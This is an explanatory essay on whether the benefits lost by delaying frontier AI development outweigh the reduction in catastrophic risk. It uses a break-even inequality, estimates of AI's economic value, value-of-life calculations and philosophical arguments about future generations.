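# Weighing the lost benefits of delaying AI against the risk of catastrophe

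## What is being weighed when AI is delayed?

Delaying AI means making systems above some level of capability arrive later than they otherwise would. Governments could do this by law or treaty, and companies can do it on their own. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused frontier training efforts in August 2026, and *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic put off training its next model by at least six weeks. Most people who favour delay fear a catastrophe, meaning an outcome that kills a large share of humanity (at the extreme, everyone) or permanently ends human control of the future. Their opponents point to the forgone gain, which is the benefit people would have had from AI during the delay. More capable AI might cure diseases, raise incomes and lengthen lives, and people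 who fall ill or die in the meantime would miss those benefits.

The benefits lost by delaying AI look limited, and a two-year delay should lose roughly twice as much as a one-year delay. A catastrophe may never happen, but the loss would be vastly larger and could not be undone. A speech published by the Australian Treasury (2026) contrasts the shocks that economists usually study, after which output falls and then rebounds, with extinction, which leaves no survivors to rebuild. Comparing the two losses requires some terms and one inequality.

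### Slowing the frontier or holding back one capability

The frontier is the most capable AI that exists at a given time. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, defines "pacing" it as controlling when developers in some jurisdiction reach a specified level of capability. The options range from a temporary pause to a monthly cap on the risk each company may impose. Even during a pause, companies could still sell the models they already have, and one way to enforce the pause is to make them spend all their computing power on serving customers. The only benefits lost to delay are therefore those that unbuilt models would have added to what existing ones provide.

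Keeping a single dangerous capability out of the wrong hands, such as the ability to engineer smallpox or hack a power grid, is a different policy. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner explains why it tends to fail over time. The cost of training the best model keeps rising, but the cost of reproducing any fixed level of performance falls quickly. Performance that once required a world-class computing cluster can often be reproduced on a gaming chip within a couple of years. A government trying to restrict a fixed capability therefore has to monitor more and more people, and the monitoring becomes less effective. Toner argues that the government can realistically gain only an "adaptation buffer", a limited period in which defenders know what is coming and can prepare.

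The time gained by delay may also help attackers more than defenders. In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Commey (2026) models a laboratory that withholds one model with both harmful and protective uses, and finds that this delays only people who can't get something similar elsewhere. In the model's baseline, well-resourced attackers find a substitute after about 1.05 years on average and ordinary defenders after about 1.43, so the restriction delays defenders for longer. Commey assumed those rates rather than measuring them, and adds that release can still be the worse choice once casual misuse and irreversible losses are counted. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) argue more generally that limits on what developers build and how it spreads hinder good uses as well as bad ones, and they want societies to put more effort into adapting to AI alongside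 such limits.

Slowing frontier AI development affects more than either kind of access control does. It delays both medicine and weapons design. It also affects the risk that humans lose control of AI, which Toner explicitly leaves out of the argument against nonproliferation. This is the kind of delay whose harms and benefits are hard to compare.

### The basic terms

The expected value of a choice is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A 1 percent chance of one death therefore counts as a hundredth of a death. Economists often convert such risks into money using the value of a statistical life, the amount governments assign to preventing one expected death, which is about $10 million in the United States. The Stanford economist Charles Jones, whom Gilson (2026) interviewed, calculates that removing a 1 percent chance of one death is worth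 $100,000, more than a year of American GDP per person.

Discounting means counting a later benefit for less than the same benefit now. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) uses 3 percent a year as a middle value, so a year of life about 23 years away counts for about half as much as a year of life today. This rate represents pure impatience. His models account separately for the chance of dying before the benefit comes, using a hazard rate.

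A hazard is the chance per unit of time that death or catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) gives the example of a hazard of 0.01 a month, which adds up to 0.12 over a year. The probability of catastrophe within the year is then 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11 percent. It is slightly below 12 percent because each month's hazard applies only if catastrophe has not already happened. The hazard of ordinary death works the same way. Healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries die at a rate of about 0.07 percent a year, and Bostrom points out that anyone who stayed at that rate would live another 1,400 years on average.

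The tail of a probability distribution is its rare, extreme end. In a fat tail, probability falls so slowly as severity increases that extreme outcomes dominate the average. For example, a handful of wars account for most war deaths, so a historian who sampled only quiet decades would badly underestimate the average death toll.

The comparison also depends on whose interests count. The person-affecting view includes only the interests of people who already exist, while the impersonal view also includes the lives of possible future people. Bostrom notes that individual death is the danger that stands out on the person-affecting view, while existential risk, the risk of losing humanity's whole future, becomes central on the impersonal view.

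### The break-even condition

Let p₀ be the probability of catastrophe without a delay, and p₁ the probability with a delay of T years. Let L be the loss in a catastrophe and c the forgone gain per year, both in the same unit, whether that is lives, years of life or dollars. Going ahead at full speed has an expected loss of p₀ × L. Waiting has an expected loss of p₁ × L, plus the forgone gain of c × T. Waiting is the better choice when its total is the smaller of the two, and that rearranges to

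Δp × L > c × T

The net risk change, Δp (p₀ − p₁), is the fall in the probability of catastrophe that a delay causes, minus any rise it causes by other routes. The break-even risk reduction is the value of Δp at which the two sides are equal, c × T / L. The same test applies to extending a delay. Another month is worth having if it lowers the risk by more than a month's forgone gain divided by L.

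This simple form overstates the loss from delay. If a catastrophe happens despite the delay, it wipes out the benefits AI would have brought, so the delay did not cause their loss. Strictly, c × T should be multiplied by 1 − p₁, where p₁ is the remaining risk. The correction is negligible when that risk is 1 percent, but at 40 percent it reduces the loss from delay by two fifths.

The whole risk, p₀, has dropped out of the inequality, leaving only the change, Δp, although people tend to argue about the whole risk. If the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent with or without a delay, the delay's only benefit is some extra years of life before the catastrophe, which is a different argument. If the chance is only 2 percent and a delay would halve it, the risk falls by one percentage point, which can be worth a great deal. As an illustration, the AI Futures Project puts the chance of irreversible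 AI takeover at 75 percent at full speed and about 40 percent under a system of outside risk assessment, though it says it is highly uncertain about these figures. Taken at face value, they give a Δp of 35 percentage points, which is the number to put into the inequality.

The same distinction arose when Jones asked how much money to spend on reducing AI risk, a question with the same structure. According to Gilson, Jones ran 10 million simulations with different values for the unknowns, and in about a third of them the best amount to spend was zero, either because the risk was negligible or because spending did too little to reduce a real risk.

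Gan's central point is that delay reduces risk only if safety research turns the extra time into protection, and that nobody has measured how well it does so. Following earlier work by Bostrom, Gan separates two sources of danger. "State hazard" builds up for every month that a model of a given capability is in the world. "Step hazard" comes with each advance to a stronger model, however fast or slow the advance. Slowing down therefore adds state hazard and does not by itself change step hazard, so the total hazard rises unless researchers learn something useful in the added months.

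Δp can be negative, meaning that delay raises the risk of catastrophe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, argue that faster technological development across the board can lower the chance that a catastrophe ever occurs, partly because it shortens the time a civilisation spends at each dangerous level of technology. Bostrom lists more practical ways a pause could backfire. Work may move to less scrupulous developers or into military programmes, or chips and algorithms may keep improving during the pause, so that progress is explosive when it ends. If effects like these outweigh the safety gained, a larger L makes delay look worse, because the larger loss multiplies an increase in risk.

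### A worked example with lives

Bostrom puts the number of deaths worldwide at about 170,000 a day, or 62 million a year. *How many people die and how many are born each year?* (Ritchie and Mathieu, 2023) gives 63 million for 2025, which supports Bostrom's figure. The Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) puts the world's population at 8.2 billion in July 2026. If the unit is the life of a person now alive and the catastrophe is extinction, L is 8.2 billion.

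Suppose that AI, once it arrived, would prevent a tenth of all deaths. A one-year delay then costs 6.2 million lives. Dividing by 8.2 billion gives a break-even risk reduction of 0.076 percentage points, or roughly one chance in 1,300. If AI would prevent every death, the delay costs 62 million lives and the break-even figure is 0.76 points, about one chance in 130. Both the lives and the threshold grow in proportion to the length of the delay, provided that population and death rates hold still:

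| Length of delay | AI would prevent a tenth of deaths | AI would prevent all deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Six weeks | 0.7 million lives; 0.009 points | 7 million lives; 0.09 points |
| One year | 6.2 million lives; 0.076 points | 62 million lives; 0.76 points |
| Ten years | 62 million lives; 0.76 points | 620 million lives; 7.6 points |

These thresholds are low compared with the AI Futures Project's illustrative 35 points, which would justify about 46 years of delay even if AI ended death. But for someone who thinks a year of waiting would barely change the odds, the right-hand column is a serious obstacle to supporting delay. And 62 million deaths are an enormous loss by any ordinary standard.

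The example treats every death as an equal loss. This is more reasonable in the column where AI stops ageing, because a person of eighty who died a year too soon would lose about as many future years as anyone else, so counting lives comes close to counting years. In the other column, AI prevents only a tenth of today's deaths and leaves ageing alone. Most of the people it saved would be old, with fewer years ahead of them than the 40 or so that Bostrom assumes for the average person alive, so the break-even figure would be lower than 0.076 points if counted in years of life. The example also leaves out income and everything else that makes life better without making it longer, and including these would raise c.

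### What people dispute

The inequality is simple algebra, which few people in the debate over delay dispute. They disagree about what to put into it, and some also disagree about whether to use it.

One dispute is whether the forgone gain is bounded. In the example, it cannot exceed the lives of everyone who dies during the delay. But Bostrom warns that a brief moratorium could become a permanent ban, in which case the loss would keep growing. Another question is how much people value great wealth. Economists describe this with the risk aversion coefficient, γ, which measures how fast the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer. In the standard utility function, a γ above 1 gives bounded utility, meaning that well-being has a ceiling no amount of consumption can exceed. *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, an article from Jones's institute at Stanford,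 SIEPR, describes how much the extinction risk people would accept in return for growth depends on their tolerance for risk.

Another question is how bad the worst outcomes would be. If L, the number of lives lost, is 8.2 billion, the break-even thresholds are small but not absurdly small. On the impersonal view, L also includes everyone who might have lived later, which pushes the thresholds towards zero. Bostrom's 2003 paper "Astronomical Waste" used the value of those future lives to argue that even very long delays could be worth it if they lowered existential risk. People also disagree about how likely the extreme outcomes are compared with milder disasters, and past experience is little help in estimating the odds of events that have never happened.

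The remaining dispute is about which decision rule to use. Maximising expected value lets a one-in-a-billion chance of losing a trillion trillion lives outweigh the certain loss of six million. Philosophers use "fanaticism" for the general view that any sure good is worse than some tiny chance of a sufficiently enormous good. Some accept it as an unwelcome consequence of consistent reasoning, and others take it as proof that the reasoning has gone wrong. A different rule, maximin, is to choose the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. It uses no probabilities, so it can be applied even where nobody has a defensible estimate of Δp.

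## How much is lost when AI's benefits arrive later?

When benefits are added up over the whole future, the loss from delaying AI is roughly proportional to the length of the delay under a wide range of assumptions. It can therefore be approximated as c × T, where c is the loss per year of delay and T is the number of years. This holds even though AI's benefits are growing, which would seem to make a year without them a greater loss later than now. The size of c is much less certain, because it depends mostly on AI systems that do not exist yet.

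### Moving the whole path back

Suppose AI's benefits rise from zero and level off at B a year, and a delay of T years moves the whole path later without changing its shape. By some distant date, the delayed path has run for T fewer years, so its total lacks the last T years of the original path. If the original benefits had levelled off before those T years began, each of those years is worth B, and the loss before discounting is exactly B × T, no matter how fast the benefits rose.

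For example, suppose benefits climb steadily to $1,000 a year per person over 20 years, then level off. A one-year delay leaves each person about $50 a year worse off for two decades, until the delayed benefits also reach $1,000 a year. The losses add up to $1,000 per person, equal to one year of full benefits.

The loss from delay is the area between two curves, one a shifted copy of the other. In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Ord similarly treats the value of humanity's whole future as the area under a curve of value over time, and the value of changing its course as the area between the old curve and the new one. This works only if value can be added up and assigned to particular dates. Even very large estimates of the loss treat it as proportional to the length of the delay. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) describes the view that humanity loses access to a new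 galaxy with each year of delay, but replies that humanity "could lose the cosmos" by going extinct.

With discounting, the loss grows slightly less than in proportion to the delay. At Bostrom's middle rate of 3 percent, a one-year delay in the example loses about 0.74 × B and a ten-year delay about 6.5 × B, so the longer delay loses nearly nine times as much instead of ten. Ord rejects discounting of this kind, partly because experiments suggest that people are roughly indifferent to when a benefit reaches somebody else. On that view, the loss is the full B × T.

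The derivation also assumes that delay doesn't change when humanity ends. Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024) shows how much depends on this assumption. If humanity ends on a fixed date, say when the sun burns out, delaying all progress by a year adds a year at today's quality of life and removes one at the final, higher quality. The loss is the difference between the two. But if humanity ends because somebody invents a technology that kills everyone soon afterwards, delaying all progress by a year also delays the end by a year. People live through all the same years, plus an extra one at today's quality, so nothing is lost by the delay. The essay takes no position on which kind of ending is more likely.

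### Growth that never levels off

Not every technology has a plateau. In *Generative AI*, Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2026) give the example of the lightbulb, which did have one. It raised productivity growth while people were adopting it, and the effect faded once the market was full. *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI* (2026), by the same economists, contrasts such inventions with general-purpose technologies, which keep improving and lead to further inventions, and with "inventions in the method of invention", which make research more productive. Both of these kinds raise growth for much longer. If AI raised growth forever, there would be no B to multiply by T, and the dollar gap between the delayed path and the original would widen forever.

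The gap in well-being behaves better, because an extra dollar matters less to a richer person. Economists often use log utility, in which well-being rises by the same amount every time consumption doubles. Let g be the extra growth rate that AI brings and ρ the discount rate. After a delay of T years, people have missed T years of extra growth and never make it up, so the logarithm of their consumption is lower by g × T at every later date. The discounted sum of that permanent loss is about

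g × T / ρ

per person. (This slightly overstates the loss, since the gap takes T years to open. The exact figure is g × (1 − e^(−ρT)) / ρ².) If AI adds one percentage point to growth, a one-year delay leaves people about 1 percent poorer than they would have been, forever. With a discount rate of 3 percent, that is as bad as living on 1 percent less for 33 years.

The loss is still proportional to T, but it no longer has a natural limit. Cutting the discount rate from 3 percent to 1 percent triples it, and with no discounting it grows with the length of humanity's future. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) points out that log utility has no ceiling; a γ above 1 would restore one. The usual claim that the forgone gain is linear is therefore better supported than the usual claim that it is bounded.

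Forecasts of g vary widely. BMO Economics, the research arm of a Canadian bank, reports that the US Congressional Budget Office expects generative AI to add about 0.1 percentage points a year to total factor productivity (output from given amounts of labour and capital). In November 2025 Anthropic estimated that current models could add 1.8 points a year to labour productivity, but later cut its estimate to between 1.0 and 1.2. The table treats each figure as extra growth in consumption per person, and expresses the loss from a one-year delay as an equivalent number of years with 1 percent less consumption.

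| Forecast | Extra growth a year | Growth effect stops after ten years | Growth effect never stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congressional Budget Office | 0.1 points | 1 year | 3 years |
| Anthropic, revised | 1.0 to 1.2 points | 10 to 12 years | 33 to 40 years |
| Anthropic, first estimate | 1.8 points | 18 years | 60 years |

The third column is undiscounted, and discounting at 3 percent would reduce it by about 15 percent. The last column uses g × T / ρ with the same discount rate, and it goes well beyond the evidence because the budget office forecast only a single decade. Anthropic's first estimate also concerned models that already existed, which a pause at the frontier would leave in use. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares a forecast by Daron Acemoglu with one by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel. The two forecasts use the same formula but reach very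 different answers because their assumptions differ.

### What AI is worth today

The best direct estimates of AI's present benefits come from asking people how much they would need to be paid to go without it. In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) offered each American user they surveyed a random sum between $1 and $500 to give up all AI chatbots for a month. The average value they inferred rose from $98 in July 2025 to $124.50 in March 2026. The median in March was only about $11, so a minority of heavy users account for most of the total. Multiplying the averages by the number of users gives a consumer surplus (the value people get beyond what they pay) of $116 billion a year in 2025 and $172 billion in 2026. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* puts the July 2026 figure at $183 billion.

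The choices were hypothetical, which may have inflated the answers. But 12 percent of respondents refused even $500, and the calculation excludes any value above that amount. It also leaves out companies' profits and any effect on the rate of scientific discovery.

People would keep using the tools behind the $183 billion during a pause at the frontier, so the cost of a year's delay is the lost growth above today's level. Between July 2025 and March 2026, the annual surplus rose by $56 billion, of which about $31 billion came from existing users valuing the tools more. The rest came from new users, partly in combination with the higher valuations. The $31 billion is only a rough guide to what better models added, because existing users may have learned to use the tools better, and better models may have attracted some of the new users. Over the next four months, the value per user fell slightly,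 which also makes it hard to infer the value of a new model from these figures.

As a rough calculation, suppose the surplus keeps growing by $67 billion a year, as it did between July 2025 and July 2026, for ten more years and then levels off at $670 billion above today's level. A one-year delay would then cost $670 billion, spread over about a decade. At $10 million a life, the deaths of the 206 million Americans aged 18 to 64 would be a loss of about $2,060 trillion. The delay would therefore break even if it reduced the risk of that loss by about 0.03 percentage points, or one chance in 3,100. That is a little under half the figure for an AI that prevents a tenth of all deaths.

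Effects on output are harder to find. According to FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*, American workers estimated that generative AI saved them 1.6 percent of all work hours in late 2024 and 2.2 percent in the second quarter of 2026. Even if workers had turned every saved hour into output, the resulting gain in output would have grown by less than half a percentage point a year. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries, and nine in ten reported that AI had no effect on their firm's productivity over the previous three years. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by an average of 1.4 percent over the next three.

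The information sector, which covers publishing, broadcasting, telecommunications and data centres, may be an exception. FRED Blog's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) reports that output per worker there rose by 13.7 percent in the year to the second quarter of 2026, against 2.17 percent in the whole economy. But the sector's average growth since 2010 was already 7.68 percent, and it employs only 1.8 percent of workers. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, conclude that AI's effect on national productivity has been small so far, and that the recent pickup probably has causes that predate the spread of generative AI. They still think large and lasting effects are likely.

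Judging by these findings, measured output in 2026 would probably be little different if every generative model since late 2022 had arrived a year later, though many users would have missed something they value. The findings are much weaker evidence about a delay that starts now, because the argument that it would forgo large gains depends on systems more capable than any in these data.

The gap in the evidence is widest in medicine, the source of the lives counted in the earlier worked example. A clinical trial of an AI tool compares patients treated with and without it, so it can show what patients would lose if hospitals adopted that tool slowly. The loss from pausing frontier AI development depends on how much sooner systems not yet built would find new treatments, which a trial of an existing tool cannot measure.

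### What makes the loss smaller

Holding back one capability gives up only the uses that need it. If a company stops its model from helping to design viruses, some vaccine researchers lose a useful assistant, but programmers and translators are unaffected. The company can also keep part of the benefit by giving selected users early access. In Commey's baseline, a policy that gives chosen defenders first access produces benefits at half the rate of an open release with safeguards, though Commey picked those values for illustration. Commey also adds a loss from delay that is directly proportional to the waiting time.

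Leaks in a restriction reduce the loss further. If ordinary defenders find substitutes as quickly as Commey assumes, a two-year restriction deprives the average defender of the capability for only about 1.1 years, and a permanent one for about 1.4 years. The loss therefore doesn't grow in proportion to the length of the restriction. This doesn't apply to a pause that binds every leading developer, because then nobody has a substitute to offer.

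Slow adoption is probably the most important reason to expect little loss in the first few years of a delay. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, asked American workers which of their main tasks they use generative AI for, and describe adoption as "widespread but shallow". In two out of five kinds of task, more than 20 percent of the workers who do the task use AI for it, but the share is never above 70 percent. Much of what existing models could do for people is therefore still unused, so benefits can keep rising for some time after the most advanced models stop improving.

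A delay still causes a loss when adoption is slow. If firms take ten years to absorb any new model, a one-year delay means they finish absorbing it a year later, and the undiscounted loss is still B × T. The loss comes later, however, so discounting reduces it. At a 3 percent discount rate, the loss from a one-year delay is about 0.85 × B if benefits take ten years to reach the plateau and 0.57 × B if they take forty. The loss shrinks much more if firms can do the slow part, such as retraining staff and reorganising work, with the models they already have. They are then ready for the better model when it arrives, and make up some of the lost time. There is some support for this possibility in Bick and colleagues' finding that workers with more experience of generative AI use it for more of their tasks, which suggests that learning on current tools carries over to new uses.

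The argument is weaker for scientific research. A few laboratories could start using a much stronger model immediately, without waiting for millions of office workers to change their habits. Slow drug development doesn't support the argument either, because a drug that researchers discover a year late also enters trials a year late.

Developers may also catch up after a pause. In Gan's model, a company's computing power keeps growing while it waits, so it progresses faster when it resumes. The next milestone is delayed by the full length of the pause, but the last one is delayed by less. The two curves therefore converge, and the area between them is smaller than B × T.

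### What makes the loss larger

Compounding matters most if AI speeds up research, including research on AI. A one-year delay then sets people back by a year of growth at the much faster rates that come later. *The Economics of p(doom)* uses 30 percent annual growth as an optimistic assumption. If growth were 2 percent without AI and 30 percent with it, a one-year delay would leave people more than a fifth poorer at every later date than they would have been without the delay. The loss from a short delay would still be proportional to its length, but the loss per year of delay would be roughly 28 times as large as in the example where AI adds one point to growth.

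A delay can also take away services that people already have. Gan models a company that spends a year using all its computing power for safety research, then develops new models on the original schedule while putting all its spare computing power into safety. Customers receive nothing for 30 months. They lose all the value of the first two years of service but only 13 percent of the value over five years, because the later services are so much more valuable. A less disruptive version starts with 7.5 months of safety research, and works if Gan's central assumption about how productive that research is holds. Customers then lose about half the value of the first two years and 4.1 percent of the value over five years. For either policy, quoting only the five-year figure would understate the loss to people who need the service now.

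The loss also depends on whether people can get later what they missed. Someone who waits a year for a better translation tool loses a year's use of it. A pupil who leaves school the year before a good AI tutor arrives never has it at school, and may earn less for decades as a result. The shifted path shows the same benefits arriving a year later, but not that they go to different people. B × T is still the right total if B includes the lifelong effects of each year's benefits, but a survey about giving up chatbots for a month is unlikely to pick up those effects. They would be largest for people who die waiting for a treatment that would have extended their lives.

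## How large is the loss from a catastrophe?

Nobody has ever observed a catastrophe that killed most of humanity, so L, the loss if one happens, must be calculated. Its size depends mainly on whose lives count. If only people now alive count, L is 8.2 billion lives, and economists have a standard way of putting a monetary value on risks to those lives. Including future people can make L millions of times larger, though critics dispute how long humanity would otherwise survive and whether AIs could carry on something of equal value.

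### People alive today

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, calculates how much to spend on AI safety if avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 a person. The work grew out of a comparison with Covid-19, when Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP by reducing economic activity in the face of a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent. Jones's baseline for AI is a 1 percent risk of extinction, well below the median answers of 5 and 10 percent in a survey he cites of more than 2,500 AI researchers.

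The model assumes that AI arrives on schedule, so the forgone gain plays no part in it. (Jones asks in a separate paper how much risk faster growth is worth.) A typical person lives through one dangerous period of T years, at the end of which extinction either happens or doesn't. During that period, the person divides each year's income between consumption and spending on safety. If x is the amount spent on safety, the risk is

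δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

Here δ₀ is the risk with no spending, φ is the share of that risk that money can remove, and α measures how quickly money removes that share. The best x makes one more dollar spent on safety worth exactly as much as the consumption it replaces.

In the baseline, half of the 1 percent risk is removable and the dangerous period lasts ten years. Spending a whole year's GDP would eliminate half of the removable risk, a share that Jones calls ξ. A life is worth $10 million, or about 180 years of average consumption, the risk aversion coefficient γ is 2, and future generations have zero weight.

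An approximation in the paper shows where the result comes from. By the end of the ten years, a 40-year-old has about 30 years left instead of 40, and after light discounting, that remaining life is worth about 120 years of consumption. Removing half of a 1 percent risk to it is therefore worth 0.6 of a year's GDP. Jones then subtracts 1/(ξT), which is 0.2 in the baseline and grows as spending becomes less effective. This leaves 40 percent of GDP every year, which Jones considers too large for the approximation to hold. The approximation understates how quickly the returns to safety spending diminish, and it ignores that each further cut in consumption hurts more than the last. The full solution corrects both and comes to 15.8 percent of GDP a year for ten years, which removes two-thirds of the removable risk and leaves a risk of 0.67 percent.

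| Change from the baseline | Best spending, as a share of GDP |
|---|---|
| No change | 15.8% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| The dangerous period lasts 20 years | 10.2% |
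| Future people count, as many as are alive now | 29.5% |

Making the spending much more effective lowers the best amount from 15.8 to 12.5 percent, because less money then does the job.

Jones runs 10 million simulations in which the initial risk ranges from 0 to 2 percent, the share of that risk that can be removed ranges from none to all, and the value of a life ranges from $5 million to $15 million. The best level of spending averages 8.1 percent of GDP and is at least 1 percent in about 65 percent of the runs. If the initial risk can be as high as 10 percent, the average rises to 20.7 percent. These averages depend on ranges that Jones chose, and nobody has measured how much risk a year's GDP would remove.

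In the third of runs where the best amount is zero, even the first dollar buys too little safety to justify spending it, because ξ × T × the willingness to pay is less than 1. At baseline, this product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6, or 3. It falls to 0.6 if the spending is a fifth as effective or the removable share is a fifth of its baseline value, and to 0.3 if the initial risk is 0.1 percent.

Delay is another way of paying for safety, so the same value of life applies. Suppose a delay costs each American 1 percent of a year's GDP per person, or about $850. The delay breaks even if it lowers each person's risk of death by 0.0085 percentage points, or about one chance in 11,800.

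Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, reach a similar conclusion using the cost-benefit rules that American agencies already apply to road safety and pollution. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people. Ord's estimates for the next hundred years are 10 percent for AI, 3 percent for engineered pandemics and 5 percent for nuclear war. From these, Shulman and Thornley calculate that the average American has about a 1 percent chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next decade, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

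Shulman and Thornley then consider a package of precautions that would cost less than $400 billion over ten years and, they assume, lower the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. This would save an expected 181,500 American lives. At $7 million a life, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range, and with a steep 7 percent discount rate, the benefit is $646 billion. About 80 percent of the years of life saved belong to Americans alive today, so the benefit exceeds the cost even if foreigners and future people are not counted. With the department's main figure of $11.8 million a life, a 3 percent discount rate and the 0.5-point reduction that Shulman and Thornley find more realistic, the benefit is over 20 times the cost.

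The 0.1-point reduction is the weak point. Shulman and Thornley defend it by asking readers to imagine many worlds like ours and judge whether the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. Most of the money goes to preventing pandemics, with at most $10 billion for AI safety and governance. Their calculation is good evidence that governments undervalue L by their own standards, but it helps little in estimating Δp for a delay to AI.

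The value of a statistical life also has limits as a measure of L, because agencies derive it from what people will pay to avoid small risks, often about one in 10,000. Multiplying it by the AI Futures Project's illustrative 35-percentage-point change in risk gives $3.5 million a person, which few people could pay. The method is more reliable near the break-even point, where the changes in risk are small.

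### People who might live later

Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) begins with an apparent argument for speeding up technology. The Virgo Supercluster, which includes our galaxy, contains roughly 10¹³ stars. If each star could support 10 billion people, the supercluster could hold 10²³ people at a time, and every second of delay in settling it would lose more than ten trillion potential lives. If computers could run human minds, the loss would be about 10²⁹ lives a second. For a utilitarian, who wants the most total well-being, speeding up technology by even one second would seem to do more good than almost any charity.

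Bostrom nevertheless concludes that reducing existential risk matters more than avoiding delay. Galaxies last for billions of years, so the years or decades of delay that people could realistically cause would lose only a tiny fraction of the future that extinction would eliminate. He calculates that lowering existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

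Suppose a mature civilisation produces value c a year for D years, so that the loss from a catastrophe, L, is c × D. A delay of T years loses c × T, so it breaks even if it reduces the risk of catastrophe by c × T / (c × D), or T / D. The value per year cancels, so the break-even reduction for a given delay depends only on the length of the future, and is the same whether a second of delay loses ten trillion lives or 10²⁹. If D is a billion years, a one-year delay breaks even if it reduces the risk by one chance in a billion. The phrase "astronomical waste" originally meant the value lost through delay, but according to the wiki entry *astronomical waste*, many writers use it for the loss from extinction.

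The argument depends on future benefits continuing to add up, with little or no discounting. Bostrom thinks it could still hold with some discounting, but the 3 percent rate used earlier is far too high. At that rate, an endless stream of benefits is worth only about 33 years of undiscounted benefits, and delaying the whole stream by a year reduces its value by about 3 percent. A one-year delay would then have to reduce the risk of catastrophe by about 3 percentage points to break even, which is higher than any one-year figure in the earlier example with existing lives.

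Without discounting, the argument justifies almost any delay that makes humanity safer. With a billion-year future, the AI Futures Project's 35 points would justify waiting 350 million years, compared with about 46 years if only people alive today count. Shulman and Thornley say this overshoots, because a government that accepted the argument would have to impose extreme sacrifices on its citizens for minuscule reductions in risk. It might pay researchers large salaries to stay away from any technology with even a slight existential risk, or regulate so cautiously that people missed cures for their diseases. Voters would vote such a government out, so they want governments to use ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which they think would reduce existential risk by almost as much. This is a strong objection to using Bostrom's argument to guide democratic governments, but it doesn't show that L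 is smaller.

### Later dangers

Bostrom's enormous figure assumes that humanity will have a very long future if it avoids extinction now. In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that this assumption is hardest to justify for people who think the present is very dangerous. If new technologies make this century dangerous, even newer ones could make later centuries dangerous too.

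Thorstad starts from a simple model by Ord, in which every century of human life has the same value v and every century brings the same risk of extinction r. The expected value of the future is then

v × (1 − r) / r

If r is 20 percent, the future is worth only four centuries. If r is 0.1 percent, it is worth nearly 1,000.

If a policy removes a fraction f of this century's risk and leaves all later risks alone, it raises the chance of getting through the century by f × r. Getting through is worth v / r, which is the value of this century plus everything expected afterwards, so the policy is worth f × v. The risk cancels because a higher r leaves more danger to remove but reduces the value of the future being saved. Even a policy that removed all of this century's risk would be worth no more than one century of human life. If r is 20 percent, a one-point reduction is worth about five years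 of human life, compared with Bostrom's 10 million.

A constant risk has much the same effect as a discount rate. The table shows what survival is worth under different assumptions. It also shows how much a one-year delay would have to reduce risk to break even, if the delay loses a full year of the value humanity would otherwise have had.

| Assumption | Value of surviving | Break-even for a one-year delay |
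|---|---|---|
| A billion years, no discounting | 1 billion years | one in a billion |
| Extinction risk of 0.1% a century | 100,000 years | one in 100,000 |
| Extinction risk of 20% a century | 500 years | one in 500 |
| Discounting at 3% a year | 33 years | one in 33 |

Thorstad also lets the value of each century grow. If it grows in proportion to the number of centuries that have passed, removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth 0.5 times the value of the present century when r is 20 percent, and 50 times when r is 0.2 percent. If it grows with the square of the number of centuries, the multiples are 4.5 and 49,950. Fast growth produces enormous values only if the later risks are small.

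Thorstad thinks the best way around this problem is the "time of perils" hypothesis that the risk is high now but will soon fall to a very low level. If the risk is 20 percent per century for two centuries and 0.1 percent per century after that, removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth 16 centuries. If the dangerous period lasts 20 centuries instead, the same reduction is worth only 0.4 centuries. Thorstad compares this to a person who has a 20 percent chance of dying each day. They should do a lot to survive if the danger lasts a weekend, but if it lasts a year, they will almost certainly die whatever they do and would do better to enjoy the time left.

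Thorstad is unconvinced by three common reasons for expecting such a fall in risk. Humanity may grow wiser, but unifying the world's countries, for example, would increase the interests that any one government represents by a factor of at most about twenty. Space settlements would protect against asteroids, but probably not against a hostile superintelligence in the next few centuries. An early version of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's growth model predicts that rich societies will eventually buy safety, but it treats consumption as the source of risk, when most of the feared dangers come from technology. It also assumes that societies spend the ideal amount on safety.

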